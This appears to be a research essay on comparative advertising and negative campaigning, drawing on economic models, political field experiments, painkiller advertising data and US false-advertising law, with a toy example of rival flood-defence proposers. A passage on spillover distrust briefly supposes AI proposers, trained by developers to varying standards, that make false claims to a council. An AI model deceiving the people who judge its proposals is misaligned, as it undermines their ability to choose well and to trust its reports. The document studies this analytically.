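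The strong firm therefore wants to keep buyers ignorant. The weak firm wants to inform them, but advertising only its own product is useless, because the strong firm will cut its price to $9 and still sell to everyone. Neither firm reveals anything if the law bans comparisons, but if the law allows them, the weak firm advertises the features of both products and gains a small market. Buyers are better off, mainly because the strong product is cheaper. But the total gain to buyers and firms falls, because the weak product's low price leads 2.5% of buyers to choose it even though it is worth at least $8 less to them.

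Comparative advertising makes no difference when the products are similar in quality, because both firms reveal everything without it. Each wants buyers to know how the products differ, since buyers with a clear preference will pay more. Buyers also don't always gain when a weak firm uses comparisons. Anderson and Renault analyse another pattern of tastes, in which strong preferences are rare but there is no limit to how strong they can be, and find that comparisons leave buyers worse off over an intermediate range of quality gaps.

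The model's prediction that weaker firms attack market leaders fits American painkiller advertising fairly well. Tylenol had the largest market share and was the main target of comparative ads, while Advil, in second place, spent the most on them. Tylenol also ran some comparative ads, which the model doesn't predict.

If the council already favours the wall, the wetland proposer has the most to gain from pointing out, say, that the wall will block the view of the river. Some residents will care about this and others won't, and the wall proposer has no reason to bring it up. A rule against discussing rival plans would protect the favourite. The timing of bids may also matter. *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, another model of competing sellers, finds that complete disclosure is almost always the only stable outcome if sellers can make comparisons and must announce prices at the same time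 as product information. A council could try to get the same result by requiring each proposer to submit its price along with its comparisons.

Anderson and Renault assume that advertisements are true and that buyers draw rational conclusions from them. They say they chose these assumptions to show comparative advertising in a favourable light, and they acknowledge that misleading advertisements might manipulate less rational buyers. The case for comparisons also weakens if firms can't directly prove how good their products are. In *Non-comparative versus Comparative Advertising of Quality*, firms that have to signal their quality advertise in the same situations as firms that can disclose it, but the cost of signalling makes the benefits to society less clear.

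### What campaign attacks contain

*In Defense of Negativity* (2006), by the political scientist John Geer, makes the best-known empirical case that attacks inform voters. Geer analysed advertisements from the American presidential campaigns of 1960 to 2004, comparing attacks with positive advertisements. He found that attacks were more concerned with issues and "more likely to be supported by evidence than self-promotional claims" (quoted in Vanderbilt University, 2006).

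One plausible reason for the difference in evidence is that people don't need much proof that a candidate wants better schools, but may well ask for proof that his opponent voted against them. A candidate who attacks without evidence also gives his opponent an easy reply.

*Fanning the Flames* (Geer, 2010) reports that attacks rose from about 20% of the content of presidential advertisements in the 1970s to about 40% in the 1990s and over 60% in 2008. Personal attacks stayed at the same level for forty years, so the increase came mostly from disagreements about policy. This is some evidence that campaigns became more negative without becoming less informative.

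*A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising* (Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay, 2007) pooled 13 sets of data on 4,873 people to test whether voters learn from political advertisements. The data compared people who had seen advertisements with people who hadn't, or the same people before and after seeing them. The average correlation between seeing advertisements and knowing the candidates' positions was 0.21, a standardised effect of roughly 0.43. The correlation was higher for students (0.37) than for others (0.20), and it varied far more between studies than chance would explain. These studies mixed attacks with positive advertisements, but the review by Lau and colleagues found only a very small advantage for attacks, which suggests that voters learn about equally well from both.

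Evidence in an advertisement doesn't make the advertisement accurate. In 1988 George H. W. Bush attacked Michael Dukakis for vetoing a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance. The veto was real and anyone could look it up, but the state's supreme court had said the bill was unconstitutional, as WNYC Studios pointed out when introducing an interview with Geer. A voter who heard only about the veto might have concluded that Dukakis disliked the pledge. Geer (2008), in a newspaper article defending negativity, concedes that many attacks unfairly isolate a candidate's votes or statements. His finding about evidence therefore shows that attacks are easier to check than self-praise, but not that they would pass a check.

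"Many" is imprecise, and even an exact count of deceptive attacks would give only the share of attacks that are unfounded, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound options that draw an unfounded attack. In the toy model with a false-alarm rate of 10%, 8 of the 24 criticisms are unfounded. A fact-checker would report that a third of criticisms were false, even though the criticism is very informative. If only 5% of plans were flawed, the same false-alarm rate would make about 70% of criticisms unfounded. Calculating the false-alarm rate from such a count would also require knowing how many candidates did nothing wrong and were not attacked.

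Polborn and Yi recognise that campaigns don't always tell the truth, and offer two reasons why their model might still be useful. Candidates avoid outright lies because getting caught would hurt their campaigns, and an attack can lead journalists to investigate the subject and give voters more reliable information. Fear of getting caught does little to prevent attacks like the one on Dukakis, which contain no outright lie.

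Geer provides evidence against the second. In 2004 Swift Boat Veterans for Truth attacked John Kerry's war record. Only about a million people saw the group's advertisements on television, but by September 80% of Americans had heard of them because journalists covered them so heavily. During the campaign "Swift Boat" received 40% more coverage than "Iraq War". Geer argues that campaigns noticed and began making attack advertisements to get into the news. Of the 19 journalists, consultants and other insiders he interviewed, 17 agreed. The coverage may have helped some voters learn whether the accusations were true, but it also spread them to people who would never have heard them and took attention from the Iraq War, which mattered more.

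### How a true comparison misleads

An audience can draw a false conclusion from a comparison even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the wall proposer correctly tells the council that the wall costs half as much to build as the pump plan. Some councillors may infer that the wall is cheaper overall, although the proposer didn't mention maintenance. Others may infer that it is the better plan. Both groups extend a comparison of one attribute to others that the proposer didn't compare.

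Anderson and Renault note that comparative advertisements usually focus on one attribute, which the advertiser may have chosen strategically. Advertisements for Advil, for example, have claimed that it is faster and stronger than Tylenol. A buyer might conclude that Advil is the better painkiller, but they point out that it can be harsher on the stomach. In another of their examples, the sandwich chain Subway compared itself with McDonald's on health. Quiznos, a competitor, then compared its own generous portions of meat and cheese with Subway's.

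What should a careful audience conclude from a partial comparison? Say that the wall and the pumps differ on four attributes, and the wall has an even chance of being better on each, independently of the others. The wall proposer has time for one comparison and picks at random from the attributes on which the wall wins. It mentions building cost. Given that it wins on at least one attribute, the wall wins on an average of 2.13, so we can expect it to win 1.13 of the other three. The chance that it wins on any particular one of them, such as maintenance, is therefore

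$$\frac{1.13}{3} \approx 38\%$$

This is lower than the original 50%. Because the proposer searched for a favourable attribute, the comparison is evidence for the wall on building cost and weak evidence against it on everything else. A councillor who keeps her estimate for maintenance at 50% therefore overrates the wall, and one who raises her estimate overrates it even more.

If the proposer had time to compare all four attributes but mentioned only building cost, the council should be much more suspicious. It should assume that the wall is worse on the other three, by the argument about silence.

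However, it is sometimes reasonable to extend a comparison from one attribute to another. Some attributes go together, because a competent engineer who controls building costs probably thinks about maintenance too. If the link is strong enough, a win on cost makes a win on maintenance more likely, even though the proposer chose which attribute to compare. Councillors who have seen many good plans may have learned this rule of thumb, and the proposer can exploit it by choosing the one attribute on which a poor plan happens to do well.

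Competition helps here because the pump proposer has a strong reason to mention maintenance if the wall does badly on it. But that reply completes the comparison only if the pump proposer gets a chance to speak and the council is still listening. If both plans will disturb the same fish, both proposers might leave that out.

### Claims that buyers can't check beforehand

Consumer researchers distinguish search attributes, which a buyer can check before buying, from experience attributes, which the buyer can judge only after using the product. The price of a hotel room is a search attribute, and the quality of the night's sleep is an experience attribute.

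*The Moderating Impact of Prepurchase Attribute Verifiability* (2000) reports experiments that tested comparative advertisements against ordinary ones. People seemed to find the two about equally believable for search attributes, which buyers can check before purchase. For experience attributes, which buyers can judge only after use, the ordinary advertisements seemed more believable. The findings gave some support to an explanation based on attribution, meaning people's ideas about why the advertiser makes the claim. For example, a hotel that says its guests sleep better than those across the street has an obvious motive for saying so, and a traveller can't check this before booking.

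Beard, in *The Effectiveness of Comparative Versus Non-Comparative Advertising*, gives similar advice about services, which customers often can't judge until they have used them. For well-known brands of non-professional services, he concludes that non-comparative advertisements are likely to work better when believability is critical, whatever the audience's age. When believability isn't critical, he thinks direct comparisons can be justified if the audience is mainly young.

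People therefore seem to distrust comparisons most when they have good reason to, since a rival can safely exaggerate a fault that nobody can check in time. Their distrust protects them from false criticism, but it may also lead them to ignore true warnings about experience attributes. Most of the things the council cares about, such as how the river will behave, are experience attributes.

The same experiments also suggest that people may trust self-praise too much. The findings imply that people would be more inclined to believe "our wall will last a century" than "our wall will outlast the pumps", though the first claim is no easier to check. A judge who is sceptical only of comparisons would favour proposers who boast over proposers who criticise. One defence of being more sceptical of comparisons is that they require the proposer to be right about two plans rather than one.

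### How many false alarms an audience can tolerate

The toy model can also show how many mistakes false alarms cause. Suppose rivals criticise 16 of the 20 flawed plans among its 100. The council considers each plan separately and rejects it if a flaw seems more likely than not. Without criticism, it approves all 100 and makes 20 mistakes.

| Situation | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans rejected | Mistakes |
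|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate of 10%, and the council knows it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| False-alarm rate of 70%, and the council knows it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate of 70%, but the council believes it is 10% | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Rivals attack 70% of sound plans, but checks dismiss nine in ten of these attacks | 4 | about 6 | about 10 |

A council that knows the false-alarm rate is 70% ignores the criticism and does no worse than before. If the council rejects every criticised plan, criticism reduces its mistakes only while the false-alarm rate is below 20%. That limit depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving a flawed flood defence is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the limit rises to 60%, and the council should accept many false alarms.

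The last row shows why the models' results depend so heavily on verification. The rivals are as reckless as before, but their claims are now checked. Assuming the checks never dismiss a real flaw, the council makes fewer mistakes than it would with honest rivals and no checks. Criticism is therefore most likely to help the council when it is specific and about something an engineer can inspect, such as a missing generator, even if the critic is thoroughly biased.

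Criticism that relies on a genuine but selective quotation is more dangerous. A council that checks only whether the quotation is real will let the criticism through, and will probably trust it more because it passed the check. The check helps only if it also covers what the critic left out, such as the court's opinion in the story about Dukakis's veto.

Inspection doesn't help the council judge predictions about the distant future. Criticism based on such predictions leads the council to make more mistakes when it treats a confident prediction as a fact that has been inspected.

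True but partial comparisons also pass an ordinary fact-check, since they contain no false statement. They reduce mistakes about the attribute they mention but can increase mistakes about the others. If the council rejects a sound plan for pumps because the wall is cheaper to build, the comparison has had the same effect as a false alarm, although the wall's proposer never said anything was wrong with the pumps.

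## What attacks do to the other options and to trust in the choice

When the wall proposer attacks the pump plan, councillors may think less of both the pumps and the attacker, and so turn to the wetland plan. In that case support moves between plans, and the council still builds something. But the attack may instead lower trust in all three plans, and the council may put off the decision. Both could happen at once. A study that measures only which option people prefer can detect the shift in support but not the overall loss of trust.

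### The candidate who stays out of the fight

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) uses a simple model to explain how a candidate who neither attacks nor is attacked can gain. In the model, each voter sticks with a favourite candidate unless another overtakes that favourite.

Suppose the council puts the three flood plans to a public vote. Each plan starts with a third of the voters, who prefer it to the others by 0 to 10 points, with every margin equally likely. The wall's proposer attacks the pumps, which lowers everyone's rating of the pumps by 2 points and of the wall by 3. The 20% of pump supporters whose margin was less than 2 points now prefer the wetland, and so do the 30% of wall supporters whose margin was less than 3. The wetland's share rises from 33% to 50%, although nobody likes it more than before.

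If the wetland plan weren't on the ballot, the attack on the pumps would help them. The pumps and the wall would both lose standing, but the wall would lose one point more. A tenth of the wall's supporters would switch, turning a tie into a 55–45 win for the pumps.

Galasso and colleagues tested the idea in the 2015 election for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. The incumbent, Marco Galdi, faced two main challengers, one of whom, Armando Lamberti, let the researchers randomise his door-to-door campaign. During the last three weeks, 20 volunteers delivered a positive message in 18 of the town's 55 precincts and an attack on Galdi in another 18. They did not canvass the remaining 19. Each group of precincts had between 15,000 and 16,000 eligible voters.

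The attack was fairly specific. According to the script Galasso and colleagues published in an appendix, volunteers said that Galdi's cabinet had changed nine times and that municipal taxes had risen by €250 a year for an average household. They also said the town was paying €1,000 a day in interest on a plant it had bought but wasn't using.

The other main challenger won 3.7 percentage points more in the precincts that heard the attack than in those that heard the positive message. With only 36 precincts, the standard error is 1.8, so the plausible range runs from about zero to 7 points. Adjusting for each precinct's electorate and 2010 results lowers the estimate to 2.7 points and the standard error to 1.1. Galasso and colleagues found that, compared with the 19 precincts without canvassing, this challenger did 3.3 points better where volunteers attacked and about the same where they were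 positive.

Galdi's share was 0.4 points lower in the attack precincts and Lamberti's was 0.8 points lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Together that is only 1.2 points, so unless some of the bystander's gain was chance, most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as minor candidates. That would fit another explanation that Galasso and colleagues can't rule out. Lamberti finished a distant third, so voters who turned against the mayor may have chosen the challenger with the best chance of beating him.

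There is also some reason to doubt the size of the effect. The researchers surveyed 857 voters after the election, and 35% of those in the attack precincts thought Lamberti's campaign was negative, compared with 23% in the positive precincts. It would be surprising if such a small difference in perceived tone regularly moved almost 4% of the vote. Galasso and colleagues also cite two American field experiments by Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson, who found little difference between negative and positive canvassing.

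To rule out party loyalty and tactical voting, the researchers also ran an online experiment with 2,971 Italians, set in an invented town called Castelgufo. Actors played candidates with similar backgrounds and no party, and respondents read that all had about the same chance of winning. Everyone saw a positive video from the mayor. One challenger's video was either a positive message, an attack on the mayor in a neutral tone, or the same attack with shouting and fists on the table. About half of the respondents also saw a positive video from a second challenger.

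| Share of respondents choosing each candidate | Positive video | Neutral attack | Aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates: attacker | 29.4% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Three candidates: target | 34.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Three candidates: bystander | 35.9% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| Two candidates: attacker | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Two candidates: target | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |

With three candidates, the bystander gained 17.1 points from the neutral attack and the attacker lost 12, each with a standard error of about 3. The target lost 5 points, which could be chance. With two candidates, the attack helped its target, as in the version of the flood vote without a wetland plan.

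Respondents had to choose a candidate, so the experiment couldn't detect a wish to reject them all. It also exaggerates backlash in one respect. The challenger used the positive video to explain how he would help tourism and local business, and the attack video to describe the mayor's mistakes on the same subjects, so respondents who saw the attack learned less about what he would do. Some may also have reasoned like the voters in Polborn and Yi's model, who infer that an attacker has little to say in his own favour. A proposer that has already submitted a full flood plan gives up less by adding a criticism.

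Even so, the council is more like the invented town than the real one, because it has no party loyalty to flood plans. If the effects were so much larger in the invented town because party loyalty was absent, a proposer that attacks a rival plan runs a real risk of helping a third plan.

### Where a painkiller's lost customers go

*Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) looks for the same spillover in the American market for over-the-counter painkillers. Jura Liaukonyte, one of the researchers, watched more than 4,000 television advertisements from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which rivals each one mentioned. The researchers combined her record with monthly figures for sales and advertising spending. Six national brands spent about $483 million on comparative advertisements, including $328 million on comparisons with Tylenol.

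The study relies on a quantity called the diversion ratio. When a brand becomes less attractive, some of its customers leave, and the diversion ratio is the fraction of them who go to a particular rival. For customers who leave brand $j$ for brand $k$, it is

$$d_{jk} = -\frac{ds_k/d\delta_j}{ds_j/d\delta_j}$$

Here $s$ is a brand's market share and $\delta_j$ is the attractiveness of brand $j$, its perceived quality minus its price. One share rises as the other falls, so the minus sign makes the ratio positive.

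Suppose Aleve raises its price by $1 and loses 50 customers, 10 of whom switch to Tylenol. The diversion ratio from Aleve to Tylenol is 10/50, or 0.2. This ratio also measures how much Aleve gains when Tylenol becomes less attractive. In the model, the customers who switch have almost no preference between the two brands, so if Tylenol became less attractive by the equivalent of a $1 price rise, 10 customers would move to Aleve. Aleve could then raise its price by 20 cents, lose 10 customers and have as many as it started with. The fall in Tylenol's attractiveness is therefore worth 20 cents per customer to Aleve.

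Anderson and colleagues inferred the ratios from the brands' advertising spending, without observing customers switch. They assumed that a firm keeps paying for attacks until the last dollar spent earns back exactly one dollar. For Aleve and Tylenol, they estimated a ratio of 0.153, with a standard error of 0.028.

This assumption also lets them estimate how much an attack harms its target. A comparative advertisement promotes its sponsor as well as criticising a rival. By one of the study's estimates, a dollar spent on comparison promotes the sponsor as much as 77 cents of ordinary advertising would. The last dollar that Aleve spends against Tylenol must therefore earn its other 23 cents by making Tylenol less attractive. But Aleve captures only 15.3% of that fall for each of its customers, and Tylenol has more customers to suffer it, with 30.5% of the six brands' sales against Aleve's 22.4%.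 Tylenol's loss in dollars is then about

$$\frac{30.5}{22.4} \times \frac{0.23}{0.153} \approx 2.05$$

Adding a few cents for the customers Aleve attracts by promoting itself gives roughly the published estimate of $2.11 (90% interval: $1.33 to $2.45). The same dollar raised Advil's profit by 33 cents (interval: 24 to 36 cents), although Advil was not involved in the attack.

Of the other spillovers that the researchers could estimate, two were not distinguishable from zero and most were between 7 and 48 cents. For example, a dollar that Advil spent against Aleve benefited Motrin by 48 cents and Tylenol by 37 cents. Motrin spent about $38 million on comparisons with Advil and Aleve and nothing on comparisons with Tylenol. McNeil owned both Motrin and Tylenol, so it gained any customer who left Advil for Tylenol because of Motrin's ads.

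The existence of a spillover is more certain than the dollar amounts. Another of the study's estimates is that a dollar of comparative advertising does only 66 cents' worth of promotion, and with that figure the calculation above puts Tylenol's loss at about $3. An earlier version of the study, by Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2012), put the loss at over $3 and Advil's gain at 39 cents. The results also depend on managers knowing what their advertisements achieve. If Aleve's managers overrated attacks, as Lau and colleagues suspect political consultants do, the firm spent more on attacks than they were worth, and the method overstates the harm to Tylenol.

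The study can't show whether attacks make people distrust painkillers in general. Its model assumes that a comparison changes the perceived quality of only two brands, the sponsor's and the target's. When Tylenol becomes less attractive, about 12% of the customers it loses go to Advil, Aleve or Bayer. The rest buy some other painkiller, such as a generic, or buy nothing, and the study doesn't separate these groups.

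### Why a ban could raise profits without helping buyers

Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on comparative advertising. They built a model of demand from their estimates, used upper limits for the missing diversion ratios, and reduced comparative advertising in steps of 10% until none was left. At each step, the brands could change their prices and their budgets for promoting themselves.

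Total advertising fell considerably. Advil and Aleve spent more on self-promotion, but this replaced only part of what they had spent on comparisons. Tylenol spent less on self-promotion because it had fewer attacks to counter. Prices and sales hardly changed, and every brand's profit rose. Tylenol spent over $2 million a month less on advertising and made nearly $2 million more in profit. Advil saved almost as much, but its profit rose by only about a quarter of the saving, presumably because it had lost a way of taking customers from Tylenol.

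The brands are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody attacked. The benefit of banning attacks is smaller than the damage from a single attack might suggest. Tylenol gains a lot if Aleve alone stops attacking it, but if every brand stops, Tylenol's rivals also become more attractive, which cancels much of the gain.

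Higher profits don't show that buyers would be better off. Prices stay about the same, so the brands' gain comes mostly from money they no longer pay to television stations. Whether buyers gain or lose depends mainly on what the advertisements taught them. Suppose an advertisement correctly warns people with sensitive stomachs that a rival pill is harsh. Under a ban, some of these people would take the wrong pill. But if the warning is misleading, a ban would save them from a mistake. The simulation would show the same increase in profits in both cases, because it includes buyers' beliefs about a brand's quality but not whether those beliefs are right.

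Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't recommend a general ban. They note that the painkiller market is mature, with well-known brands, and that comparisons may be more useful where new products keep arriving. The flood proposers might likewise prefer a ban on criticism, since it would spare them the effort of attacking and defending. The council couldn't infer from that preference whether it would choose a better plan under a ban.

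### How more rivals weaken the incentive to attack

Spillovers make attacks less attractive as the number of rivals grows. Suppose an attack costs its target 12 points of support and the attacker 3, and that support leaving a plan divides equally among all the others. The attacker's net gain in a contest with $n$ plans is

$$\frac{12}{n-1} - 3$$

The attacker gains 9 points when there are two plans, 3 when there are three, and none when there are five. When there are ten, it loses more than 1.5 points.

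Galasso and colleagues cite theory and evidence for this pattern. In a model by K. A. Konrad (2000), contestants put less effort into sabotage when they have more rivals. Amit Gandhi, Daniela Iorio and Carly Urban (2015) found that American primary elections with more than two candidates had fewer negative advertisements than two-candidate races. Campaigns in countries with many parties also tend to be less negative. These comparisons agree with the theory, though they aren't randomised, and crowded races may differ from two-way races in other ways.

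The painkiller brands nevertheless attacked heavily in a market with six national brands, perhaps partly because their advertisements combined criticism with self-promotion. If a dollar spent on comparative advertising provides 77 cents' worth of self-promotion, the attack has to recoup only the other 23 cents, whereas a purely negative attack has to recoup the whole dollar. We should therefore expect a crowded contest to discourage purely negative claims, such as "the pumps will fail", more than comparisons such as "our wall costs half as much as the pumps".

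If so, the toy model, in which every rival attacks at a fixed rate, overstates the risk to sound plans in large contests. With nine rivals, it gave a sound plan a 61% chance of drawing an unfounded attack. If each rival's rate instead fell in proportion to the number of rivals, from 10% to about 1%, that chance would be only about 10%. But true criticism would also become rarer, and some real flaws would go unmentioned.

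The number of proposers also matters less if some of them cooperate. Galasso and colleagues note that one candidate could attack a rival to help a third candidate, who might reward him later, for example with the vice-presidency, but they think such deals would be hard to enforce. Common ownership removes that difficulty, as with McNeil's ownership of both Tylenol and Motrin. If one developer entered both the wall and the wetland proposers, the wall proposer could attack the pumps and suffer the backlash, and the developer would still win if the council chose the wetland.

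### Voters who stay at home

A voter who distrusts every candidate can decline to vote, so turnout is a rough test of whether attacks cause general distrust. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* (1994), Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues varied the tone of an advertisement while keeping its pictures and sound as similar as possible. Watching the negative version lowered people's intention to vote by 5%. They reported a matching pattern in turnout at the 1992 Senate elections, and found that negative campaigns also weakened people's sense that they could influence politics.

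In an excerpt from their book *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) concluded more broadly that television had divided Americans into loyalists, whom advertising could bring back to their usual party, and apathetic citizens, whom it drove away from politics. If they are right, attacks cause both distrust and polarisation, since the people who still vote are more partisan than those who give up on voting.

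Other political scientists soon challenged the claim about turnout. Some found in national election surveys that people who remembered negative presidential advertising were more likely to vote. They also tried to reproduce the analysis of the Senate elections and reported serious discrepancies in its data. In a 1999 reply, Ansolabehere and colleagues maintained that negative advertising keeps voters at home and that "experiments, surveys, and aggregate data all point to the same conclusion".

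Each kind of evidence has a weakness. People who follow politics are more likely both to remember an attack and to vote, so surveys may make attacks seem to raise turnout when they don't. Comparing Senate elections is difficult because a close race can attract both attacks and voters. The experiment avoids these problems, but it measured what people said, soon after watching an advertisement, that they would do, not whether they voted.

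Most later studies didn't find a large fall in turnout. Galasso and colleagues list some that found no effect, such as Steven Finkel and John Geer (1998), and others that found higher turnout, such as Paul Freedman and Ken Goldstein (2002). The review by Lau and colleagues put the average effect near zero. That average may still hide a difference in timing. Yanna Krupnikov (2011) argued that attacks tend to lower turnout when they come late, after people have settled on a candidate.

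The researchers in the Cava de' Tirreni election measured both turnout and the candidates' vote shares, so the two predictions can be compared directly. Turnout was 0.7 percentage points lower in precincts that heard the attack than in those that heard the positive message, with a standard error of 2.1. After adjusting for the precincts' earlier results, the difference was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so a fall of more than about two points is unlikely. The canvassing seems to have moved more votes between candidates than it lost by keeping people from voting, although the study could have missed a small drop in turnout.

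Turnout is also an imperfect measure of trust. Someone who distrusts all the candidates may vote to keep out the worst one, and someone content with any of them may not bother. Low turnout also has different consequences from rejecting every plan, since a town still gets a mayor when many people stay at home, whereas a council that rejects every plan is left without a flood defence. Experiments with AI proposers would therefore have to let the judge reject all the plans, which the Castelgufo experiment did not allow.

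### When one deception discredits other sellers

Research on deceptive advertising provides stronger evidence of general distrust. *The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) reports a series of studies in which people who had encountered a deceptive advertisement became less favourable to later advertisements, both from the same company and from companies that had deceived nobody. The effect extended to different regions, products and kinds of claim.

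Darke and Ritchie explain this by saying that the deception activates a stereotype of marketers as dishonest, which people then apply to the next advertiser they meet. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), an article from Darke's university, reports that the effect still appeared with advertisements people saw 24 hours later. Darke told Ray that companies have to look after the accuracy of other marketers' advertising as well as their own. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) similarly found that when a product failed to live up to misleading claims, people's distrust spread to unrelated companies and products.

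These studies examined deception, not attacks. Darke and Ritchie's example complaints concern sellers who misrepresented their own goods, such as a shop that advertised discounted printers without mentioning that they were refurbished. The findings apply most directly to a proposer that the council catches making a false claim about its own plan or a rival's. They don't show that a true warning about the pumps' power supply would make the council distrust the wetland plan.

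It can be reasonable to distrust one seller because another lied. Suppose the council doesn't know how carefully developers train their proposers to be honest. It thinks there is an even chance that standards are strict, in which case 10% of proposers make false claims, or lax, in which case 50% do. Before hearing anything, it puts the chance that the wetland proposer makes false claims at 30%. Then it catches the wall proposer in a false claim. By Bayes' rule, the chance that standards are lax rises to

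$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.25}{0.30} \approx 83\%$$

After learning that the wall proposer lied, the council raises its estimate of the chance that the wetland proposer makes false claims from 30% to 43%. The council has made no error, even if the wetland proposer is honest. But if the council already knew how strict standards were, the wall proposer's lie would be no reason to distrust the wetland proposer. The council should generalise more from one proposer to the other when the same developer built both systems.

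### Deserved and undeserved distrust

As the toy model showed, a fall in average trust may be deserved, so a study also has to establish which options deserved it.

The Italian experiments can't show whether respondents judged the candidates fairly, because the actors in Castelgufo played invented candidates and there was no fact about which of them would be a good mayor. Respondents became less likely to think that the attacker would run a successful government. With three candidates, the share who thought so fell from 34% to 19% after the neutral attack, while the share who considered him politically extreme rose from 9% to about 20%. He had no party, and his description was otherwise the same, so the attack by itself made him look more extreme. The experiment didn't test whether the respondents themselves became more polarised.

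Similarly, measuring a fall in turnout doesn't show whether the candidates deserved to lose votes, and the small average fall in trust in government that Lau and colleagues found may or may not have been justified.

Darke and Ritchie found that earlier deception harmed even advertisers with superior products. For the purpose of choosing well, this distrust was unwarranted because it fell on good options. The finding shows that deception harms honest sellers, but to know whether people also became better at rejecting bad products, we would have to compare their responses to good and bad ones.

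Shoppers in an experiment on flattery also seemed too suspicious. Ray describes a study by Darke, Kelley Main and Darren Dahl in which 102 people bought sunglasses at a sales kiosk. The clerk flattered some of them before the purchase, some afterwards and some not at all. Flattery after the purchase can't have been an attempt to win that sale, yet Darke concluded that people assume the worst even without an obvious motive. Their suspicion might still be reasonable if the clerk hoped they would come back, so the study suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was excessive.

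Koslow argues in *Can the truth hurt?* that persuasive advertising can make people so defensive that they challenge honest claims for no rational reason. A proposer might therefore lose credibility by pressing even accurate criticism too hard. But research by Kent Grayson and Mathew Isaac, described in Kellogg Insight's *How to make ads that even savvy customers trust*, found that customers consider some tactics manipulative and others, such as citing a third party's ranking, legitimate. This selective distrust is more useful than general suspicion, provided that the tactics people trust really do accompany better products.

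Researchers have also tried to make people's suspicion more accurate through training. Wilson, Darke and Sengupta (2021), in *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, acknowledge that training can help people detect misleading claims. But they found that people who had learned to spot one deceptive tactic, illegitimate endorsers, became more vulnerable to another in the same advertisement, a footnote that restricted the offer. Likewise, a council that has learned to look for invented statistics about the pumps may overlook the condition under which a genuine statistic holds.

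## How commercial law polices false comparisons

Buyers are poor at spotting deception, even after training, so commercial law relies heavily on the advertiser's better-informed rivals to catch false comparisons. Tylenol's maker knows more about Tylenol than shoppers do and loses sales when a competitor misdescribes it. American and European law both let such a firm challenge the advertisement, but differ on which comparisons are acceptable and who has to prove what.

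### Suing a rival in the United States

The main American law against false comparisons is section 43(a)(1)(B) of the Lanham Act, which makes a firm liable if its commercial advertising misrepresents the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods, services or commercial activities. Congress amended the section in 1988 to make clear that it covers false claims about other people's products as well as the advertiser's own (Beebe, 2019, *False Advertising*). The section doesn't cover political speech, so a candidate can't use it to sue an opponent for lying.

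The section lets anyone sue who believes the misrepresentation has harmed them or is likely to, which could mean almost anybody. The Supreme Court narrowed who can sue in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014). Lexmark sold toner cartridges for its printers and competed with firms that refurbished its used ones. Static Control, which supplied parts to the refurbishers, accused Lexmark of making false claims about those parts. *We all stand* (Tushnet, 2014) reports that the Court unanimously held that a plaintiff must show the misrepresentation directly harmed its sales or business reputation.

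Static Control met this test although it didn't compete directly with Lexmark. Three years earlier, the law firm Arnold & Porter had listed competition between the parties as a requirement in *Not Just for Consumers* (2011), but the Court rejected that rule, according to Stanford's summary of the case. A disappointed buyer still can't sue under the section, because wasting money on a bad product doesn't harm the buyer's sales or business reputation. If similar rules applied to the flood plans, the pump proposer and perhaps the pumps' manufacturer could challenge a lie about the pumps, but the council couldn't.

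Judge Jolly (2000), in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc*, lists what the plaintiff must prove:

1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product.
2. The statement deceived a substantial share of potential customers, or could have.
3. The deception was material, meaning that it was likely to influence what people bought.
4. The product is in interstate commerce.
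5. The statement has injured the plaintiff or probably will.

The second and third are easy to prove if the statement is literally false, because the court then assumes that it misled people. If the statement is ambiguous, or true but misleading, the plaintiff needs evidence of how consumers responded, often a survey, and the judge and jury can't rely on their own impression of the advertisement. The plaintiff must show that the advertisement actually deceived people to win damages, but only that it tends to deceive them to have it stopped. Even then, the plaintiff needs some evidence that it misled consumers.

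An exception applies to false messages that an advertisement doesn't state but any reader would take from it. Courts call these false by necessary implication and treat them as literally false. Suppose the wall proposer publishes a table comparing the "total cost" of both plans, but includes thirty years of maintenance only for the pumps. The wall proposer never claims to have calculated both totals the same way, but any reader would assume it, so the pump proposer wouldn't need a survey to show how readers understood the table.

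A successful plaintiff can get an injunction (a court order to stop the advertisement), damages and sometimes its lawyers' fees. Arnold & Porter say an injunction can come within days or weeks of the suit. Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz (2009), in *With a Little Help from My Enemy*, cite a 1986 case in which the removals company U-Haul won $40 million in damages, half of them punitive, from its competitor Jartran over comparative advertisements.

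A firm can also sue for trade libel, an older claim that covers false statements about the quality of a firm's products. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. A Lanham Act plaintiff who only wants an injunction doesn't have to prove either, so the Lanham Act is usually the better choice against a false advertisement.

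### Better ingredients, better pizza

Papa John's, then the third-largest American pizza chain, adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. It later ran advertisements saying that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes while its competitors used tomato paste, and its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain", Pizza Hut, used tap water. Pizza Hut sued. It accepted that these claims were true but argued that the differences did not affect the pizza.

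The jury found Papa John's slogan and its advertisements about sauce and dough misleading. It also found two of Pizza Hut's own advertisements false or misleading. The trial court banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for the cost of corrective advertising, but Papa John's won on appeal.

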